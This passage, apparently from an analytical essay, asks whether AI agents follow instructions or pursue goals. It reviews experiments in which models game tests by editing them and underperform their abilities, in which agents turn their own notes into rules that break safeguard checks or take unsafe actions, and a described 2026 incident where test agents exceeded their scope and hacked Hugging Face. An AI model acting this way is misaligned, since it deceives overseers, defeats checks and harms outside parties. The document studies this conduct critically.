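None of the three tests uses information about who or what gave the system its goal. Orseau and colleagues' test requires a record of behaviour, Kenton and colleagues' requires the results of experiments, and MacDermott and colleagues' requires a policy and an environment. Suppose one robot seeks its charger because an engineer programmed it to, and another because of an accident in training. If they would behave alike in every situation, all three tests would give them the same result.

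Kenton and colleagues come closest to considering a system's origins, because they sometimes count the process that created the system as part of it. But they do so to find out whether anything would have adapted, not whose goal it is. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition of agency based only on the machine, not on the process that created it.

A system can pursue a goal because somebody instructed it to. If a delivery firm's programmers write a program that visits addresses in postcode order, the van will follow that order even when a closed bridge makes it absurd. If they write a program that searches for the shortest route and give it current road data, it will find a way round when the bridge closes. Both programs do what the programmers instructed, but only the second changes what it does when the way to reach the result changes. So we can't tell which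 kind of system we have just from knowing that people instructed it.

Instructions can be what makes a system goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when a system takes an instruction as part of its input, we can fully appreciate how goal-directed it is only if we count the instruction as part of the goal. For example, a robot might carry parcels to room A or room B depending on a note, with each room coming up half the time. If we ignore the note, the robot seems to choose at random, and it scores 0 bits for the goal of reaching room A, and the same for room B. If we include the note, and the robot goes to the room written on it 90 per cent of the time, it scores 0.53 bits for the goal of reaching that room.

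Economists have long assumed this about people. Korinek and Balwit describe delegation as a process in which one party works out what she wants, conveys that goal to another, and relies on the other to turn it into actions. In their account, delegation succeeds only if the second party understands the goal. Miehling and colleagues likewise say that agency, as they define it, is autonomy in the means to a specified goal. They distinguish this from autonomy in ends, which requires a system to generate its own goals.

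Some tests do take the origin of a goal into account. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, describes a scale for purpose that starts with "purely reactive" behaviour. A system one level up can restate a goal, but people can easily redirect it. The top level is "endogenous, self-directed agency", where "endogenous" means coming from within. A system that only ever pursued goals people assigned to it presumably couldn't reach the top, and an objector may reasonably say that the top level is the kind of agency that matters. But such a system could still rise well above the bottom, so even on this scale, a system that follows instructions may also be pursuing a goal.

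The two descriptions are compatible because they explain different things. A passenger's instruction explains why a taxi driver is going to the station, and her going there explains why she turns left when the main road is closed. If the cost-cutting agent passes the flat-rate test, the company's instruction likewise explains why it was trying to lower the bill, and that goal explains why it picked out the payroll servers.

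## Experiments that change the instructions and watch the behaviour

If instructions account for everything an AI agent does, its behaviour should change when the instructions change, and any behaviour that looks independent should stop when someone clearly forbids it. Researchers can test both predictions by giving a model the same task under different instructions.

A change in behaviour reveals little about whether a system is only a machine, because a system that pursues whatever goal people give it would also behave differently when given a new one. Forbidding a behaviour reveals more. If the system keeps doing what a clear instruction forbids, the behaviour most likely comes from its training. This wouldn't prove that the system has a goal of its own, since a car with worn brakes also fails to stop when the driver brakes. If the system obeys the ban, people can control the behaviour,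 but the system may still have goals.

Agents in ordinary use rarely provide such a test, because outsiders don't know what instructions they were given. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for example, people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, and some of these files probably give the agent much more freedom than others, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) also studied the site, but did not check that all the accounts belonged to machines. A startling post could therefore come from the model, from its owner's file or from a person posting directly.

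### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave language models programming tasks that nobody could finish honestly. Each task had a written specification and a set of tests, and the researchers altered the tests to contradict the specification. In their simplest example, the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to answer that 7 is not prime. A model can pass only by breaking the specification, for instance by adding a line that makes an exception for 7. The researchers therefore call the share of tasks a model passes its cheating rate.

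The researchers made two altered versions of each of 103 short problems and 349 larger tasks that involve repairing real software. One version changed the expected answer in a single test, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. They ran eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The models could see the tests, and after a failed attempt they were told which tests had failed and could try again.

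On the short problems with contradictory tests, the researchers compared four wordings of the instruction, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so the model had to disobey part of the instruction. Another wording required only a program that followed the specification, but GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time with either of these two wordings. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain if it found a test inconsistent with the specification, and not to tailor its code to the tests. With that wording, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

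GPT-5's result is strong evidence for the objector, since a few sentences almost eliminated the behaviour. The o3 result supports him much less, because o3 was given the same sentences and still did what they forbade a third of the time.

Strict wording also worked less well on the larger tasks. On those with contradictory tests, it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent, and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. With a single altered test, GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of the larger tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the short ones. The wording was strict in both cases, so the instruction can't explain the gap. The larger tasks gave the model more tools and files, and perhaps more ways to justify a shortcut.

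The instructions may have been less clear than they look. The strict wording required the model to stop, but the surrounding program reported the failed tests and let it try again, which a model might reasonably take as a request to keep going. Zhong and colleagues tested a similar possibility by telling models that they could end the task at once by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks then fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. Much of the cheating by the OpenAI models therefore seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up. But GPT-5 still cheated on about 31 of the 349 tasks, despite a clear ban and a way out.

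How the models cheated also matters, because a model with a goal should try another method when one is blocked. GPT-5 and o3 used several methods. In one task, a test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which every wording of the instructions forbade. Making the test files read-only was particularly effective at reducing Opus 4.1's cheating, although it didn't prevent the other methods. Opus 4.1's cheating therefore looks more like a habit of editing tests than a determined attempt to pass them, unless the model failed to find another way.

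### What newer models do

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models with 20 small tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Four of the five tests for each task agreed with the specification and one contradicted it. They instructed the models to follow the specification, told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and forbade them to change the test file. Each model attempted each task under six conditions, which differed in the pressure on the model and in whether it was given a note that a human auditor would review its changes.

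Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts between them, and reported the faulty test in 238. The other models made 120 attempts each. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 103, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 83 each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78. Claude also helped write the code for the experiment, but Ozer and Nti released the code and transcripts so that others can check them.

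After seeing these results, Ozer and Nti removed the ambiguity by telling the models that the specification took priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of 280 further attempts, including Gemini, which had cheated every time before.

This is probably the best experimental result for the objector. On these tasks, the seemingly widespread disposition to cheat was largely a choice between two conflicting instructions, and the models chose correctly once told which came first. But each model made only 40 attempts, and a model that cheated 5 per cent of the time would have about a one in eight chance of never cheating in that many. The guidance also combined a ban with permission to fail, as the option to ask for human intervention did in *ImpossibleBench*, so we can't tell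 how much of the effect came from the ban alone.

Some of the original behaviour is also hard to describe as a choice between conflicting instructions. Qwen edited the test file in 18 attempts and DeepSeek in 9. Nothing in their instructions permitted this, and one sentence expressly forbade it. In one report, Qwen described such an edit as fixing a bug.

The models rarely seem to have misunderstood the task. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, judged the 467 attempts that involved cheating, 103 of which were GPT-5.6 Sol's own. They agreed that the cheating model had recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 454 of them. In 163, the model also considered whether a grader or auditor would notice. Kimi usually told the user what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected, which is what we would expect from a system that had to pick one of two instructions. Gemini did not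 clearly explain the conflict to the user in any of its 120 attempts. A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour, but we can observe what Gemini told the user without relying on its reasoning.

The auditor's note changed some models' behaviour even though it neither permitted nor forbade anything new. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 per cent of attempts without the note and 75 per cent with it, and Kimi cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without it and 26 of 60 with it. The note barely changed how often DeepSeek and Qwen cheated. A model that did only what its instructions required should behave the same whether or not anyone would check. But the models may have taken the note as a hint that the user cared about honest work. The experiment needs repeating, because Ozer and Nti found the difference between models in an exploratory analysis, and the overall effect in their planned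 test was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Other recent work suggests that stricter prompts greatly reduce cheating but don't always eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested models on 23 tasks in offensive computer security, under a baseline prompt and two stricter ones. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2 per cent of the tasks under the baseline, 8.7 per cent under the second prompt and none under the third. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5 per cent, 30.4 per cent and 8.7 per cent respectively, the last of which is two tasks.

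*ProgramBench* (2026) tested whether models could rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the models had internet access, the instructions still banned cheating, but a panel of AI judges flagged cheating in 20 to 36 per cent of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. A general ban on cheating leaves a model to decide what that covers, but it is hard to see how copying a program could count as rebuilding it from scratch.

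### Notes that an agent writes to itself

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, which gives them guidance that no person wrote. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent carries these notes into a different kind of task.

The researchers first gave agents ten legitimate repair jobs. In each, the program was correct and locked, but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents worked this out from the files without being told. They then wrote notes for their own later use, often with a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers loaded these notes into new sessions and gave the agents 348 of the larger *ImpossibleBench* tasks, with that benchmark's instructions against cheating.

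Without notes, four Claude models cheated in 28 to 30 per cent of runs, and another, Claude Fable 5, in 18 per cent. With notes, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29 to 74 per cent, while Fable 5's barely changed. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of 2025, because the researchers let the agents work for longer and counted runs that reached the limit as not cheating. Still, strict wording hadn't ended the behaviour in these models.

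A second experiment used 50 safeguards that really were broken, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Each test correctly detected a fault in the program, so the agent should have left the test unchanged and reported the fault. In 82 per cent of runs with its own notes from earlier sessions, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault. It did so in less than 1 per cent of runs with a raw transcript of those sessions instead, and in 3 per cent with neither.

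This comparison makes it hard to maintain that people instructed everything the agent did. The earlier jobs and the new instructions were the same whether the agent carried forward a transcript or a note. The behaviour changed because the agent had turned a sensible repair into a general rule and then followed the rule where it didn't apply. No programmer who wants a permission check to work would accept a rule that stops the test from finding that the check fails, even though Samuel might have called that rule a subsidiary intention derived from what the programmer wanted.

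Agents also exaggerated instructions that people had actually given. In another experiment, a user told an agent during a routine clean-up that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. Later, in simulated tasks with much higher stakes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66 to 81 per cent of runs with its notes, and in less than 1 per cent without them. In one note, it had written that the user did not want to confirm actions, and added "Just proceed." The user's instruction is certainly part of the explanation, but the agent had recorded permission for some small chores as permission for nearly everything.

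### How fully a model pursues the goal it is given

Cheating is only one way for behaviour to depart from an instruction. A model can also understand a goal, have the ability to reach it and make a poor attempt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing what a model achieved with what it could have achieved:

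goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than random choice. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, and the model measures blocks well enough to average 18, but its towers average only 17. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has, whereas the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues doesn't separate effort from ability in this way.

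Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of each task separately to find out what a model was capable of. In the tower task, measurements were noisy, and the researchers told the model in its instructions that repeating them would give a better estimate. They first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well every time. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, carrying out a plan despite random disruptions, or doing all of these things together.

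Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks in the spring of 2025. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of their full abilities on the tasks that involved measuring.

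The researchers also varied the instructions, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, but even when encouraged, it performed well below its ability.

These results are evidence against the view that language models relentlessly pursue whatever goal people give them. They are also evidence against the view that the models simply execute instructions, since the instructions were clear and didn't ask for hasty work. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded short answers and quick completion, which would conflict with careful measuring. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that much of the difference in their behaviour comes from the models and not from the wording. However, the models are now old, and the researchers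 excluded those that reason at length before acting because they often invented the environment's replies, so current agents may well score differently.

### One model, three time horizons

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on what counted as completing a task, because the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

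If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the figure is more than 270 hours. If it excludes them, the figure is 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because excluding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

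Which count the objector should use depends on what the instruction was. If it was to get the task marked as solved, the model did as it was told and the figure above 270 hours is the right one. If the instruction included the rules of the task, the model often did not do as it was told. METR's definition of cheating covers both strategies that a task disallows and the use of bugs in the test environment, which the instructions might not have mentioned. So some of these attempts may have broken an explicit rule while others only defeated the purpose of the test. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, but it didn't vary the wording here to measure the effect.

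### Whether the prompts ordered the behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the most thorough case that such behaviour is often just obedience. It examines experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have, and compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to sign appropriate answers, until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

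Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers sometimes prompt language models in much the same way. In one experiment, the instructions told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information, and it gave more wrong answers than a model without those instructions. The experimenters presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities. But we would see the same result if models tend to follow instructions, and the experiment did not rule that out. In another experiment, the prompt told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs". When the model disabled a safeguard that stood in the way, the researchers counted this as scheming.

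Summerfield and colleagues make a related criticism of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which a model working for a fictional company blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair. The experiment varied whether the model had been given a conflicting goal and whether the instructions expressly forbade harmful acts. Those are the right things to vary, but the results can only show what drives the model inside that story. They point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

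Ozer and Nti's other experiments show how strongly a prompt can suggest an answer. They asked seven models to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, and told them to answer as if under pressure. This instruction made the models 2.8 times as impatient by a standard measure when it came in a fresh conversation, and 12.6 times as impatient when it followed a first set of answers. They conclude that a model treats the repeated question as a request to answer differently. They also gave the models workplace dilemmas in which one option was an improper shortcut. The models chose the shortcut once in 700 answers when they answered as themselves, and 64 times in 700 when the prompt told them to take on human impulses. But a prompt that elicits good answers can also mislead, since GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas and then cheated on most of its coding tasks.

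Summerfield and colleagues suggest a way to test whether alarming behaviour depends on a sinister story, which is to give a model two conflicting goals on a harmless subject, such as which of two desserts to recommend. The model may still waver between them. The palindrome tasks come close to this test. Their instructions conflicted and nobody's life or job was at stake, yet five of the seven models broke the specification most of the time. This result supports the view that conflicting instructions explain a lot of alarming behaviour, as does the effect of stating which instruction came first.

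Obeying and scheming can go together, since a model might deceive one person to carry out another's instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such behaviour could cause harm, but they consider it much less worrying than a model forming malign goals without instruction, and they don't think it should be called "scheming". They are right that the two cases call for different remedies, but a system that gets its goal from instructions still has a goal, and it can pursue that goal by deceiving people.

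*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of misconduct by testing agents on paired scenarios. In one version, the prompt ordered the agent to reach a performance target, and in the other it only offered an incentive. When an agent broke the rules in just one version, it was more often the one with the order, which fits the idea of excessive obedience. But some agents behaved well under the order and badly under the incentive. The researchers suggest that a blunt order triggers the model's training to refuse, whereas a vague incentive doesn't. If so, obedience to the prompt is a poor explanation for the misconduct of these agents.

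If we treated every failed test, incentive or mention of pressure as an order, no experiment could count against the objector. Summerfield and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking for control conditions that could show the instruction-following explanation to be wrong. They also accept that agents already form intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to finish a programming task.

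They answer the argument that a model capable of scheming is dangerous even if it is not inclined to scheme by saying that "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do." That is reasonable for a fully compliant model, but they report that models in the 2025 dispute over shutdown commands sometimes overrode the command even when explicitly told not to, so clearer wording did not always remove the behaviour. In the coding experiments, o3 also still cheated in a third of the short problems under the strictest wording that Zhong and colleagues tried.

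## The 2026 dispute over whether AI agents went rogue

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its AI agents' computer security skills. Although nobody had asked them to, hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the break-in on rogue AI agents, according to Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had got into outside systems during similar tests, blamed human error instead. News stories mostly described events as Altman did. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, described technology "acting on its own, without human guidance". Several critics replied that "rogue" was the wrong word, but for different reasons, some of which fit the facts much better than others.

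*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove confidential details from what they published.

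### What OpenAI told the agents

Each task required an agent to break into a practice program using one particular flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only that flaw and would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

These instructions are a problem for an argument that Deven Desai, a law scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes in an article for The Conversation. He describes what he calls the "War Games" problem, after a 1983 film in which a military computer sets out to win a simulated nuclear war and nearly starts a real one. Desai argues that if people give an AI agent a goal without controlling what it can and can't do, they shouldn't be surprised when it tries every available means. On this view,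 the people who left out the limits are at fault, and the software hasn't rebelled.

But OpenAI had stated a limit. Desai could answer that a sentence in a prompt isn't the control he means, since he and Riedl want strict limits built into the software through which an agent acts. That is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't support the claim that the agents only did as they were told. If built-in limits are needed because agents disregard written ones, then the agents don't always follow instructions.

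At least some of the agents took the instructions as a limit on what they were allowed to do. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's systems. Taken alone, the warning could fairly be read as only a rule about scoring, just as a teacher who gives no marks for answers without working hasn't forbidden anyone to leave out the working.

*AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the incident as an extreme example of specification gaming, rather than as rebellion or obedience. This fits the agents' efforts to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do properly. It fits the break-in less well, because specification gaming means following the specification literally, and the instructions explicitly ruled out other approaches. The description works only if the specification was the scoring program and not the instructions.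 The same ambiguity led to three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The human decisions behind the break-in

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI, argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that the word "rogue" hides what people did, and he describes the agents as less "rogue" than "off leash". By his account, OpenAI turned off all the model's safety mechanisms to see how far the model could go. It set the agents tasks that had no solution and that they couldn't quit. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI also left a way out of the test environment and didn't monitor what happened.

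Salvaggio may overstate the first point. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI switched off the cyber classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous hacking requests, for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to help with anything. The point isn't settled, because OpenAI withheld some details of the research model's training, and Salvaggio also relied on a report by OpenAI that Wijk and colleagues didn't check. Still, a few agents held back and gave ethical reasons, which would be odd if nothing had restrained them.

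Even if Salvaggio is right about the safety mechanisms, removing a restraint is not the same as giving an instruction. When an unleashed dog kills a neighbour's chickens, the missing leash explains how it reached them, but not why it attacked them.

His point about impossible tasks is much stronger. In the coding experiments of Zhong and colleagues, OpenAI's models cheated far less once they had an accepted way to give up. Wijk and colleagues also think the impossible tasks drove the agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and they cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI could therefore have expected some kind of cheating, but expecting it is different from asking for it. If a university sets an unsolvable exam and leaves the marking scheme in an unlocked office, it can expect somebody to take the scheme, but a student who does so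 still hasn't followed the university's instructions. Salvaggio accepts this part, and writes that nobody told the model to "go hack Hugging Face".

Salvaggio also objects to counting the agents as separate individuals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had blamed the incident on "three consecutive secret AI civilizations", but Salvaggio replies that 1,200 agents are one model run 1,200 times. Two models were involved, as he notes, but this hardly affects his point because 95 per cent of the agents came from one of them. He adds that running a model 1,000 times either gives people 1,000 chances to catch a mistake or lets the model repeat one mistake 1,000 times.

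He is right that 700 agents joining the attack is closer to one person answering the same question 700 times, in slightly different circumstances, than to 700 people independently deciding to join. This affects how much evidence the 700 cases provide, but it doesn't tell us whether the model pursues goals, since 1,000 copies of a chess program would all try to win.

Salvaggio prefers the term "stochastic flock", a play on "stochastic parrot", which describes language models as recombining the text they learned from. He allows that newer models do more than this, because developers now reward text that leads to answers a program can check. As a result, he thinks, a model acts as if it were playing capture-the-flag "even when there is no flag". He means this as a deflationary account of the mechanism, and it may well be accurate. But a system that keeps trying one route after another to find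 a flag behaves as if finding it is its goal, and that remains true even if his account of the mechanism is correct. Orseau and colleagues made the same point about AlphaGo's network.

### Whether a model can question a plan

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay for the magazine Noema, Archer and Nobel Suhendra argue that the idea of rogue AI contains a contradiction. People who fear rogue AI imagine a system intelligent enough to handle any situation in the real world, but too literal to see when carrying out a request has become absurd. Archer and Suhendra think no system could be both, because plans often fail in the real world, and a general intelligence has to be able to ask whether a failure is just an obstacle or a sign that the plan makes no sense.

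They think language models lack this ability. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue a story that earlier text began and can't experience the story as absurd. A person can step back from a plan she has taken over from others and either reject it or make it her own, and she is fully responsible for it only once she has done so. On this view, the break-in shows a limit to how general AI is, and there was nobody in the machine who could have gone rogue.

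Some of what happened supports them. Many agents concluded that their tasks were impossible, at which point most employees would go back to whoever had set the work. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the behaviour outside the group, and none of those agents did so. Some saw no easy way to reach a human, but they didn't look for one. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on, commenting "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That sounds very much like extending a plot, though people have also done terrible things because everyone around them was doing them.

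Other agents did question the plan. One came across another agent's attack on Hugging Face, wrote that this was malicious activity it should avoid, and took no part. In another case, an agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the other agents whether anyone objected. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access to something), and the first agent dropped the idea.

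Archer and Suhendra could answer that having second thoughts is also a familiar story, and that the agent that refused was extending a different plot. They may be right, but if both joining and refusing count as extending a plot, no behaviour could show that a model had questioned its plan. Their claim would then have to rest on an argument about what happens inside the model or about what experience is, and the Hugging Face incident would not be evidence for or against it.

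The supposed contradiction is also less serious than Archer and Suhendra suggest, because an agent can notice a problem with a plan and go ahead anyway. The agents' instructions ruled out what they did, and some of them wrote that it was out of scope before they did it, so they weren't literal executors who failed to see that something was wrong. Nobody sees a contradiction in an intelligent swindler who knows that his clients would object. To fear rogue AI, people only need to imagine a system that recognises an objection and disregards it. Archer and Suhendra may reply that writing down an objection is not the same as understanding it, but the effect on Hugging Face would have been the same either way.

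### Why some agents joined and others did not

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Most of the other 500 probably never had to decide whether to join. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents that were exchanging messages while the attack was accelerating, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined. Clear refusals were rare. Besides the agent that stayed out, Wijk and colleagues describe one that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but it went on using stolen login details.

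One agent refused to join the attack that hundreds of others joined, although as far as we know the same kind of restriction applied to all of them. This makes it harder to say that the instructions settled what the agents would do. Obeying the instructions can't explain both why hundreds joined and why one stayed out, and the one that stayed out was the one that kept to what OpenAI had written. Something other than the restriction must account for the difference.

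There are several ordinary explanations, however, so this is not a clean test. The agents had different tasks, some of them impossible. They had read different messages, and some had much more time left than others. A few were copies of a different model. A language model's output also usually involves some chance, so the same model can respond differently to the same text. A better test would restart one agent many times from the same point and change only the wording of the restriction, as the coding experiments did. If some copies joined and others refused even with identical wording, this would show that the instruction didn't determine in practice whether an agent joined, but not that any of them had a goal.

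Messages from other agents may explain much of the behaviour. The agents sent one another requests and assignments, and Wijk and colleagues think they may have taken these as instructions. A researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover whether this training caused the behaviour.

Even if the agents were following orders, no person wrote those orders, and Step 1 of the objection is about instructions from *humans*. An assignment that one agent writes and sends to another is more like the notes in *The Memory Trap*, which the agents wrote for themselves. Most agents also did not seem to need an order. An AI model analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found a direct assignment or a division of labour among the reasons of only 25.

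That analysis, like much of the investigation, should be treated with some caution. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say the copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. They didn't check the sorting of the 100 agents in detail, and their finding that agents often knew they were doing something unintended comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the numbers could be some way off. It is much more certain that some agents recognised the limit and crossed it, because Wijk and colleagues quote what several of them wrote.

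### The Associated Press and the word "rogue"

On 23 September 2026, the Associated Press Stylebook, a guide that many American journalists follow, posted that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, quotes the rest of the post, which told journalists to "avoid language that gives them human characteristics". The Stylebook defined anthropomorphising as ascribing human traits, emotions or behaviours to non-human things, such as animals or inanimate objects.

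Meir had announced similar guidance earlier, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. It told journalists to avoid giving AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and to remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims.

Supporters of the advice worry about how human terms affect readers. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that such language in policy can shift attention away from the developers and institutions that make and use the systems. Davis (2026), in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can make them seem more threatening. These are good reasons to choose words carefully, but they don't establish whether the agents broke their instructions.

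In Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli says that journalists make the problem worse when they borrow the companies' humanising language. She compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. She writes that the child had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and had not escaped containment or attained superintelligence.

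The comparison makes the headlines seem less dramatic, but it is awkward for her side. A child who wants to play a game and works out how to get online, without being told to, is an agent with a goal. If the AI agents were like the child, they would be agents in quite a demanding sense. The child apparently hadn't been told to stay off the Wi-Fi, so the AI agents' behavior would also be worse than the child's.

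Critics of the post also made reasonable points. Landymore quotes Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic, who doubts that a style guide should make confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and said that people often use mental words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI went further and insisted that AI systems clearly think and understand, because they can solve famous mathematical problems. All three work for companies that sell AI. Shevlin's point is the most useful, because Dennett's intentional stance uses mental words similarly, to predict behaviour. Ball's examples are evidence of ability, which is different from wanting anything.

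The AP's definition is also too broad to be useful for deciding which things have goals. It lists animals among the things to which people wrongly ascribe human traits, but a hungry dog does want to eat.

The same organisation accepts that AI systems can act autonomously in some sense. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the May 2026 edition describes AI agents as systems designed to "act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution". The two positions are consistent if "autonomously" only means unsupervised.

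A journalist could follow the advice exactly and still report the most worrying fact about the incident, for example by writing, "OpenAI's agents used methods that their instructions had ruled out, and got into another company's systems." That sentence attributes no thoughts or feelings to the agents.

### Where the two sides really disagree

Nobody disputes that the agents acted unsupervised, and Salvaggio even criticizes OpenAI for failing to monitor them. The claim in Tuquero's headline that agents hacked "without any input from humans" is true if it means that no person picked the steps, but not if it means that people had no part, since they trained the models, wrote the tasks and started the runs.

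The sides disagree about whether the agents acted against instructions, and the evidence favours those who say "rogue". Trent's claim that rogue AI is really obedience doesn't fit agents that were told to use one approach and used another. Desai's picture of software without specified limits doesn't fit them either, unless the only limits that count are those that software enforces. Salvaggio's argument is compatible with the evidence because it doesn't require the agents to have obeyed. OpenAI's own decisions can have made the break-in likely even if the agents broke their instructions. Whether they broke them is a separate question from who should answer for the break-in.

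It is much harder to say whether the agents acted for a goal nobody gave them. The break-in was probably a means to a goal they had been given. The test had set them to get a passing score, and of the 100 agents whose reasoning the AI model sorted, 97 showed an interest in learning about the program that would score their work. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that had coordinated much of the cheating and seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after a search there found nothing that would help with the test. We would expect this if breaking in was only a means, as in the test with the mouse and the cheese. Samuel could have called the break-in a subsidiary intention, though one that OpenAI would certainly have rejected.

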